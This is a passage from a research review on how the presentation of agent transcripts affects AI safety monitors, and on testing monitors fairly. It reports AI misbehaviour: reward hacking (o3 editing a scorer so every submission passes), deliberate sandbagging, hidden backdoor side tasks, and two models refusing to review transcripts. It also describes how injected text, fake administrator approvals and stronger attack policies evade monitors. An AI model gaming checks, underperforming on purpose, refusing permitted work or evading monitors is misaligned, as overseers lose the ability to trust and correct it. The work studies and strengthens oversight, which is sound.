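For the first property, they used 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, which were probably missing from many of the judges' training data. Adding an explanation of the new term raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%, while an irrelevant explanation made no notable difference. Explanations gave no consistent benefit on 779 requests in Arabic, French, Japanese and Korean, probably because most of the judges had already learned the regional terms. Explanations changed verdicts more often when a request contained words that are rare in web text, which suggests that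 they mainly affect judges that have not already learned how to classify the request. The explanations never changed the right answer, so a judge that kept its verdict was not always wrong.

Changing the definition affected the judges' verdicts less than it should have. The original policy covered five topics, including self-harm, sexual content and misinformation, and allowed neutral information about most of them. One new version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of the five topics as unsafe, even a question about where to find help. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5% on average. Removing the original definition barely affected their accuracy. Apollo Research found much the same when it deleted the definition of a failure from its monitoring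 prompt.

The judges could follow a strange definition of unsafe content if it didn't conflict with what they had learned. When only mentions of a ball sport counted as unsafe, most of them were over 95% accurate. But that definition also made every request about the usual sensitive topics safe, and the Claude models and the small Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of these wrong.

Alloula and colleagues then removed the word "safe" from the task and asked the judges to sort requests into category 1 or category 2, defined by the same topics as before. Steerability more than doubled. Accuracy under the two changed definitions rose in eight of ten comparisons, in one case from 58% to 68%. In one of the other two it fell from 68% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. Clearer instructions may explain part of the gain, because the numbered version also gave a separate rule for each topic, whereas the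 original asked the judge to decide whether the content was "high-severity".

These results are a problem for the proposal to use familiar tasks. The numbered categories probably helped because they made the task *less* familiar, so a learned definition no longer interfered with the written one. Calling the job "content moderation" would have the opposite effect. This does little harm if the learned definition is close to the intended one, as it is for a leaked password. The further apart the two definitions are, the more often the monitor will apply the wrong one.

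The evidence comes from short chat requests and replies, and agent transcripts may be different. When Weng and colleagues gave judges of agent transcripts a more lenient policy, the judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts. Models' judgments about self-harm and sexual content may be harder to change than their judgments about what an agent is allowed to do. The policy changes also differed, since Weng and colleagues relaxed the threshold for every risk at once, while Alloula and colleagues reversed the rule for particular topics.

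It is also unclear whether the judges of agent transcripts changed the right verdicts. Human annotators labeled half of the main sample differently under strict and lenient standards. If the same was true of the 200 transcripts in this test, about half the verdicts should have changed, so some judges changed too few and others too many.

### Detectors trained for a different harm

A classifier trained for one kind of harm can adapt even less. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 on two sets of cases. In a hand-built set of 60 tool calls, it caught 85% of the violations and flagged 9% of the harmless calls. In cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads, it caught 54% of the attackers' instructions and flagged 10% of the users' ordinary requests. These rates imply that d' fell from about 2.4 to 1.4, so the lower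 catch rate reflects a weaker ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones, not just a higher threshold for flagging.

Ray's explanation is that a taxonomy of harmful content transfers only partly to an agent's breaches of policy. That is plausible, but the test can't establish it. The 54% is 19 of 35 instructions, and the classifier received each one without the surrounding conversation. A sentence such as "Send the rent to this new account" could be a user's harmless request or an attacker's attempt at theft. The set was also difficult for general models, with AUROC ranging from 0.66 to 0.86 across 23 judges.

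The mismatch can be much larger. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared specialised detectors with general models simply asked to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. Some of the harmful requests were plain, and others were inside a jailbreak, wording meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules.

| System | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmful requests in a jailbreak caught | False positive rate on plain requests |
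|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 80% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 5% | 55% | 1% |
| Lakera Guard | 67% | 78% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 90% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | 2% |

(The paper's summary table appears to have the headings of the two catch-rate columns the wrong way round, since its own breakdown by type of harm matches the order given here.)

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard recognised jailbreak formats but missed the same kinds of harmful request when they were stated plainly. According to a post about the study, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, some detectors would flag anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The comparison is a little unfair, because these two products were built to detect jailbreaks, not harmful content. The post argues that a misuse filter in real use has to handle both. A customer who used either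 product as a general safety filter would have been badly protected.

Specialised detectors have improved since those tests in early 2025. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems in *BELLS-O* and found that the best specialised ones now match the best general models at content moderation. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests with no false positives, while the general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% with a false positive rate of 0.3% and was slower. When the task matches a classifier's training, a small specialised model can be an excellent choice.

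Specialised jailbreak detectors still often flag harmless requests that use jailbreak wording. Their median false positive rate on these requests was 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for the general models. Lakera Guard had the highest catch rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% and flagged 12.5%. These rates give a d' of roughly 0.8 for Lakera Guard and 2.2 for GPT-5.4.

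Whether those flags are errors depends on what the operator wants to detect. Waibl and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent, so they labelled a harmless request inside a jailbreak prompt as harmless. An operator who wants to know about every attempted jailbreak would count many of the same flags as correct.

The same problem can make general models look bad. Two dedicated detectors scored highest on the test for prompt injection, text that tries to take control of a model. One of them, PIGuard, caught 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But the researchers asked the general models about harm rather than injection, and they acknowledge that a more specific prompt might narrow the gap.

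### The agent's instructions and authority

Recasting a safety question as a different task can also remove evidence, because the usual format for that task may have no place for it. For example, a content moderator who can't see the user's request can't tell whether a password was leaked or is a dummy that the user wanted published.

*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) measured the effect of hiding the user's request from one guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash. On AgentHarm, a benchmark in which the user asks the agent to do something harmful, the catch rate fell from 83% to 76%, while the false positive rate stayed about the same. On AgentDojo nothing changed, presumably because the guard could still see the attacker's instruction in the history.

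When the guard could not see the user's request, it seems to have relied partly on the agent's explanation of what it was doing. Removing that explanation as well lowered performance on AgentHarm by another 4.4 points, but removing it while the request was visible did not lower performance. It is risky for a monitor to rely on the agent it is checking to find out what the user wanted.

One remedy is to add the user's request to the familiar format, and the AgentHarm result suggests that this helps. But false claims of authority can mislead a monitor that takes authority into account. When Ray added a short statement to the 35 AgentDojo instructions saying that an administrator had already approved them, the miss rates of eight of 11 judges rose significantly, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B's rose from 23% to 80%. Two Claude models missed slightly fewer, but the difference was not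 significant.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) therefore argues for showing the guard less. The guard would be a separate model that sees only the user's latest message and decides whether it explicitly confirms the action the agent is about to take. An attacker's text in a web page or file could not mislead the guard because the guard would never read it. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a related defence, in which a separate model reads the user's original request and the list of tools, and writes a rule for each tool. The software checks every call against those rules and allows it, blocks it or asks the user.

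Both designs replace a broad question about safety with a narrow one about permission. They would probably stop the agent from publishing the live password, since the user never agreed to that. They are less suited to catching harm that the user authorised, such as a phishing email the user asked the agent to write.

### The order of events and who wrote what

Suppose the agent asks whether it may publish the settings file. In one run it waits for approval before copying the file, and in another it copies the file first and gets approval afterwards. The code change is the same in both runs, so a reviewer who sees only the change can't tell whether the agent waited for approval.

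Adding the history is not always enough if the monitor still judges each action by its content. *From Denial to Detour* (2026) describes calls that an agent may make after a technical fault but not after a refusal. In that paper, a guard that had the history but judged each call by its content stopped most of the forbidden calls, but it also blocked most of the legitimate ones. A monitor that kept a record of earlier refusals stopped the forbidden calls and let the agent recover from faults.

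Some breaches don't appear in any single run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) gives the example of a scheduling agent that offers a slot at 10 when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and at 11 when it is a confidential interview. Either offer looks innocent on its own, but the 11 o'clock offer reveals the interview to anyone who knows the pattern. The paper classifies existing guardrails by what their designs allow them to observe, without running them, and finds none that compares two runs. Code review and content moderation have the same limit, since both normally judge one item at a time.

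Authorship is easier to preserve, and Ray tested whether judges use it. He took 123 tool calls and wrote two versions of the context for each, differing only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output, which had no authority to give instructions. A judge that ignores the source can give the unauthorised version the higher risk score at most 50% of the time, counting ties as half.

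A judge with 7 billion parameters scored 97%. One with 3 billion scored 56%, mostly because it gave both versions the same score in 108 of the 123 pairs, and one with half a billion did so in every pair. So clear labels can work, but a small monitor may not use them, and no monitor can use them if the designer has merged the tool outputs into the agent's reply.

### Harms outside the borrowed category

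A monitor may also miss a type of harm because the borrowed task doesn't include it. BELLS-O has 11 categories of harmful content, which Waibl and colleagues partly based on the systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They left out one of those risks, loss of control, because they considered it not applicable to the systems they were testing. That is reasonable for a test of chat filters, but loss of control is one of the main reasons for monitoring agents, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence of how well a filter would monitor them.

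General models have gaps as well. In the 2025 comparison by Mariaccia and colleagues, GPT-4 caught every plain request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons but only 30% of the harmful requests for expert advice, compared with 20% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3% for DeepSeek V3. Llama Guard 4, which was weaker than these models in most categories, caught 47% of the expert-advice requests. The general models received no list of harms, so they presumably applied their default criteria for "harmful", which mostly excluded this category.

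An obvious alternative is to keep the familiar layout but ask the real safety question. Some evidence supports keeping the layout. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote agents' tool calls as shell commands, the false positive rates of four of five specialised guards rose by 21 to 47 points on the AgentDojo cases. A 40-line program that converted the commands back to the original layout removed the whole increase, with no change to the guards' instructions. This fix was certain to work because it restored the guards' original input exactly. It would not work on arbitrary code written by an agent, which may have no simple tool call to recover.

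The evidence for the other half comes from the experiment with numbered categories, which used chat requests, not agent transcripts. Nobody seems to have combined the two by showing a monitor an ordinary code change with the user's request and asking it to choose between category 1, "the agent did something the user had not authorised", and category 2, "it did not".

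## How can a monitor be tested on the presentation it will meet in use?

A company can run that experiment on its own monitor without waiting for researchers. It can present the same cases in two ways and count how often the verdict changes.

Suppose the monitor currently reads a log of a coding agent's commands (version B). The company wonders whether it would catch more if it read a code change instead, with the user's request and the agent's commands in the description (version A). Both versions ask whether the agent did anything the user had not authorised. The test has six steps:

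1. Collect cases known to be bad and a much larger number known to be harmless.
2. Render every case in both versions.
3. Have people check that neither version has lost or gained a relevant fact.
4. Write several wordings of the instructions for each version.
5. Using harmless transcripts in the format the monitor will meet in use, find the threshold at which each version gives the false positive rate the company can afford.
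6. Run both versions on the bad cases and on new harmless ones, and compare the catch rates.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Software can do part of the third step. If a program can rebuild the original log exactly from version A, the conversion has lost nothing. It may still have added something, such as a heading that reads "exposed credentials", which would give the monitor the answer. To check for this, each reader can look at one version and write down what the user asked for, what the agent did and in what order, and who wrote each piece of text. Readers of the two versions should give the same answers.

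The versions should also differ in only one respect. Guan, Wang and colleagues took unusual care over this in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Some of their tests compare runs in which an agent received an outside influence, such as a hint about the answer, with runs in which it did not. The monitor has to say whether the influence changed the agent's behaviour. The researchers told the monitor that the agent had received the influence even when it had not, so the two requests differed only in the agent's record.

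Testing every combination of two renderings, two task framings and two lengths takes eight versions. The comparison would show, for example, whether code review instructions help only when the monitor is given code. Length needs a separate check because a code change is usually shorter than the log it came from, and monitors miss more in long transcripts.

The company needs several wordings because rewording alone can change a judge's verdicts. If five wordings of version A catch between 70% and 77% of the bad cases and five wordings of version B catch between 62% and 68%, the difference between the versions is probably real. But five verdicts on each of 200 cases are not 1,000 independent results, so the tester should average the verdicts for each case before calculating uncertainty.

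Both versions should also get the same amount of work. A company that spent a year polishing one prompt and an afternoon writing the other is mostly comparing effort. If it picks the best wording of each version, it should do so on cases it won't use for the final comparison, because the wording that scores best on one set of cases tends to do less well on new ones.

### A control for clarity

Version A might do better simply because it is tidier than a raw log. Telling familiarity from clarity takes another version that is just as clear but unfamiliar. Here is part of the password case as a code change:

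```
request   Repair the status page. It cannot load its settings.
new file  public/settings.env
+         REGION=eu-west
+         DB_PASSWORD=plum-anvil-42
```

Version C keeps the order and spacing but uses invented symbols, with a key at the top:

```
key       [~] is a created file, [%] is a line placed in it
request   Repair the status page. It cannot load its settings.
[~]       public/settings.env
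[%]       REGION=eu-west
[%]       DB_PASSWORD=plum-anvil-42
```

People should be able to answer questions about A and C equally fast and equally accurately. Programmers have read thousands of code changes, so the readers should be people who haven't, or who have practised with both A and C. If C is unfamiliar, an open model should have higher perplexity on C than on A. This is a rough check, because the open model's perplexity is only a proxy for what the monitor saw in training.

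Suppose version A catches 148 of 200 bad cases and version B catches 130. If C catches 146, clarity explains nearly all of the gain, but if it catches 131, familiarity is the better explanation. The company might adopt version A either way. The control matters more to someone deciding which format to try next, because tidying a log and imitating a code review are different kinds of work.

### Counting the disagreements

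Here are the full results for versions A and B, with the threshold for each set at a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Version B catches it | Version B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Version A catches it** | 118 | 30 |
| **Version A misses it** | 12 | 40 |

The 118 cases that both versions catch and the 40 that both miss say nothing about which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 42:

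statistic = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

If the versions were equally good, each of those 42 cases would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split at least this uneven would occur with a probability of about 0.0055 (about 0.008 by an exact calculation, which is better for small numbers). Version A's catch rate is 74% and version B's is 65%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 15 percentage points, so the gain is probably real but could be small.

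Using the same cases for both versions makes the test more sensitive. If the company had tested each version on a different set of 200 cases and got the same catch rates, the probability would have been about 0.05, because chance differences in difficulty between the two sets could have explained more of the gap.

The company should count the harmless cases in the same way, because a threshold that flags 1% of one set may flag a different share of the next. Suppose it runs 5,000 new harmless transcripts. Version A alone flags 31, version B alone flags 26 and both flag another 21. McNemar's statistic is 25/57, or about 0.4, so there is no sign that version A caught more harmful cases simply by flagging more transcripts. If the monitor scores from 1 to 10, there may be no threshold that flags 1%. For example, if 0.6% of the harmless cases score 8 or more and 2.3% score 7 or more, the monitor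 needs a finer scale.

### A million harmless transcripts

A false positive rate of 1% on a million harmless transcripts means 10,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 800 hours. If the traffic also included 100 bad transcripts, version A would find about 74 of them and version B about 65, with the same 10,000 false alarms either way.

A company that can't spare 800 hours needs a lower false alarm rate. It should compare the versions at that rate, because the version that does better at 1% may not do better at 0.1%. Measuring such low rates also takes many harmless transcripts. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* of them, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 transcripts with no false alarms.

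Some common summary scores hide this problem. Guan and colleagues reject accuracy and F1 because both depend on how common bad cases are in the test. A monitor that catches 99% of bad cases and clears 99% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.99 if half the cases are bad, but only 0.66 if 1% are. They multiply the two rates instead:

score = catch rate × (1 − false positive rate)

This gives 0.98 in both situations. It suits their purpose of comparing models that misbehave at different rates, but it penalizes false positives too lightly for choosing a monitor when harm is rare. A monitor with a catch rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% scores 0.86, while one with rates of 80% and 0.1% scores 0.80. On the million transcripts, the first would raise 50,000 false alarms and the second 1,000.

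### Finding bad cases

When a company takes its bad cases from past incidents, the way it found those incidents can decide the result. If its current monitor, version B, found all 200, then version B is certain to catch every one of them, and version A, the new presentation, can't do better. The company needs incidents that came to light in other ways, such as complaints, outages or random checks.

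Most organisations have too few real bad cases, so they invent some. Storf and colleagues ran the largest test of whether this works for monitors, using 2,000 invented transcripts to choose their prompts. Half came from a system in which one model wrote a whole run in a single response, another rated how realistic it was, and the first tried again. In the other half, one model played an agent with a secret goal while another made up the results of its tool calls.

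They then tested the monitors on 7,500 runs in which agents worked in real software sandboxes. The tasks ranged from extracting error logs to scheduling a meeting. In half of the runs, the agent also completed a harmful side task, such as installing a backdoor. The researchers had assigned the side task and then removed the instructions for it from the transcript.

The monitors chosen on invented transcripts detected scheming in these more realistic runs, but heavier tuning on the invented transcripts led to overfitting instead of further gains. A company could therefore compare a modest number of presentations on invented transcripts, which are easier to produce, and then test the best few on realistic ones. It shouldn't keep tuning them on the invented ones.

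This is encouraging, but all three sources produced transcripts in the same format, so the study shows that a prompt can carry over from invented events to real ones but doesn't show that it still works when the layout changes. The researchers also excluded runs in which the agent failed to complete its side task, about 49% of all runs with one. Many companies would want to know about failed attempts too.

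Storf and colleagues also noticed that quality control can make a test too easy. A model that checks whether an invented transcript contains scheming is doing almost the same job as the monitor. It will discard the cases it fails to recognise, so the monitor, which probably misses similar cases, will never be tested on them. They told the checking model what attack the transcript was meant to contain, so it only had to confirm the attack was there.

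### Transcripts that look artificial

A monitor's test results can vary greatly with the "attack policy", the method used to generate the attacks. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) describes a test by its red team, the staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses. One monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the attack policy.

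A tester could easily have stopped too early, seen only the low end of that range, and reported that the monitor was excellent. The full paper, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), reports that the existing attack prompts alone would have given miss rates of 0.5% or less. The researchers spent several weeks looking for stronger attacks without success before finding three separate ways past the monitor.

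Weak attacks also produce too few misses to compare presentations. Out of 200 bad cases, a monitor would be expected to miss about 46 at a miss rate of 23%, but fewer than one at 0.2%, which leaves almost no room for another presentation to do better.

The paper also reports that attack policies can add artificial features to transcripts that affect the monitor's judgement, and can fail to reproduce important features of real incidents. Artificial features could plausibly make an attack easier or harder to detect, since an odd phrase might reveal it, while a scenario that looks like an exercise might make it seem harmless.

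Such features can also favour one presentation over another. Suppose the invented agents tend to mention their instructions to do harm. A full transcript includes that remark and a code change does not, so a monitor would score higher in the test with the full transcript. Real agents would not make the remark, so that advantage would disappear in use.

### MALT

METR ran into this problem when it built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks, released in October 2025. In some runs the agents misbehaved without prompting, including 103 with *reward hacking*, or getting credit for a task by cheating. To get examples of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, METR had to instruct a model to do it. The model often wrote in its reasoning that the user had told it to sabotage the task.

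METR had another model remove those remarks. All the reasoning went through the same editing, including that of agents METR had not instructed, so that a monitor could not identify the bad cases by traces of editing. This is good practice for anyone converting transcripts to a new format. METR checked 100 runs and found no incorrect edits, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

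Simple monitors did fairly well on MALT. The best reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, and caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs at a false positive rate of 5%. Monitors needed to see the agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging, but seeing it made little difference for reward hacking. METR suspects that sandbagging often leaves no trace in what the agent produces. The instructions may also explain part of the difference, since METR told the model not to get caught in its code or outputs. Either way, a code review presentation that leaves out the reasoning would probably keep most of the evidence of reward hacking but lose much of the evidence of sandbagging.

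METR also gave the monitors four altered versions of the agents' reasoning, modelled on hard-to-read examples from real systems, and the monitors' results hardly changed. Some versions were shorter or vaguer, and some mixed languages. In one, a clear account of finding an email address and password became "Found thing in file place".

This is close to a paired test of familiarity, because the agents' actions stayed the same while the prose became much stranger. The result is evidence against a large effect, though it is less surprising for reward hacking, where the monitors barely needed the reasoning. The test also did not change the transcript's layout or the monitor's task, and making the prose vaguer removes some facts as well as making it less familiar.

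METR itself does not think a strong result on MALT is enough to show that a monitor would detect real risks. The natural examples are few and similar, and the prompted ones are often obvious. METR also found its reward hacking cases partly by searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", which over-represents agents that describe what they are doing.

The harmless runs also have limits. METR had people review 1,014 of them. It presumes that another 8,229 are harmless but estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong, so even a perfect monitor would appear to have a false positive rate of about 6% on them. METR therefore reports its monitoring results only on reviewed runs. On 1,014 runs, a measured false positive rate of 1% means about ten false alarms, and the true rate could be from 0.5% to 1.8%. On a million transcripts, that range is roughly 5,000 to 18,000 false alarms.

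### The same transcripts a year later

Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests in October 2026 with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

Every model recognised the plainest cases, so these are no use for comparing presentations. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program to solve a contest problem, but instead edited the scoring function so that its program would always pass. It explained in its reasoning that the official scorer would treat every submission as correct.

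Hall and Thompson also found that catching more of the misbehaviour meant accepting more false alarms. At 5%, a million harmless transcripts would produce 50,000. They conclude that the models they tested don't seem a feasible way to catch nearly every bad case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The standard correction for a monitor's errors shows why the second job is easier:

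true share of bad cases = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (catch rate − false positive rate)

If a monitor with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 6.5% of transcripts, the estimated share of transcripts that should be flagged is 1.5/75, or 2%. Nobody has to work out which flags are correct to get this estimate. But if the false positive rate is 6%, the estimate falls to about 0.7%. A company that uses this method therefore has to measure both rates in the format it uses, and again if it changes the format.

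Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they reasonably stayed as close as possible to METR's wording so that the studies would be comparable. A company replacing its monitor with a newer model would care more about having a monitor that works, and it should check for refusals first.

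They also repeat a warning from METR's investigation of the hacking incident. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. A test set should therefore include bad cases in which the agent gives a plausible, innocent account of what it did.

### How developers test their own monitors

OpenAI explained in October 2026 that its internal monitoring has several layers: activation probes (usually small classifiers that read a model's internal state instead of its text), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to what these layers find.

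Each layer may receive a different presentation, so a new rendering could help the reviewer without helping the probes. An investigative agent presumably chooses much of what it reads, and therefore partly determines its own presentation.

It is also possible to improve one layer without improving the result. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag invented attacks, but not how often those attacks survive later filters and reach a person. GovAI, a research organisation, recommends publishing the figures for each stage, which anyone could then multiply:

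overall catch rate = share of activity monitored × share of attacks sent to human review × share of those that reviewers escalate

Multiplying invented rates of 95%, 70% and 90% gives an overall rate of about 60%. Suppose version A raises the first monitor's catch rate by nine points, but the extra cases are subtle and a later filter discards them. The middle rate stays at 70%, and the company gains nothing. A paired test should therefore follow each case through the whole system.

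GovAI also criticises OpenAI's finding that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. The result shows little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. OpenAI's October account lists a broader set of tests, including recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming.

The mixture makes sense because each source has a different weakness. Recorded incidents are real, but they include only harms that somebody has found. Simulated attacks can cover harms that nobody has found yet, but they may look artificial. Current traffic has exactly the format the monitor will meet in use, although very little of it is harmful. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly divides the testing of models themselves into static tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing.

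A company can run the paired test on live traffic without labelling all of it. Say it sends a million transcripts to both versions, and each flags 10,000, with 6,000 of them flagged by both. People need to read only the 4,000 that version A alone flagged and the 4,000 that version B alone flagged, or a random sample of each. The counts of bad cases in these two groups are the numbers that McNemar's test needs. This method can't find the bad cases that both versions miss, so the company can tell which version is better but can't measure what share of all bad cases either one catches.

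Live cases are especially important if a model reviews its own work in the same conversation, because stored cases can make such a monitor look better than it is.

### Claims for outsiders to check

Developers choose what to publish about their monitors, and some have begun to let outsiders check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and try to verify or falsify its safety claims. monika_j and Hobbhahn apply this to six claims about monitoring, including that monitors cover every setting in which the developer uses AI internally, that they would detect a *rogue internal deployment* (an AI system running inside the company outside its safeguards), and that the monitors themselves are trusted.

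Presentation affects at least two of these. Different internal tools may record an agent's work in different formats, so a monitor can nominally cover all the tools but work well on only some. Evidence that a monitor would detect a rogue deployment also applies to the model, prompt and format tested. An evaluator could ask for the catch rate in each format, measured at the false positive rate the company uses in practice.

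A first trial has begun, in which six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside OpenAI (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). One of their four questions is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers judge how much the results cover.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests that better measurement could inform how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs. According to AISI's primer, the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are currently "poorly understood".

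The agents are also changing. Since May 2026, Taylor and colleagues have tracked the properties that make agents possible to monitor, as part of AISI's testing of new models before release. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* calls for sources of labelled transcripts that developers can easily refresh as agents change. Bad cases taken from last year's agents may contain clues that this year's agents no longer leave, and a presentation chosen because it made those clues easy to see could lose its advantage.
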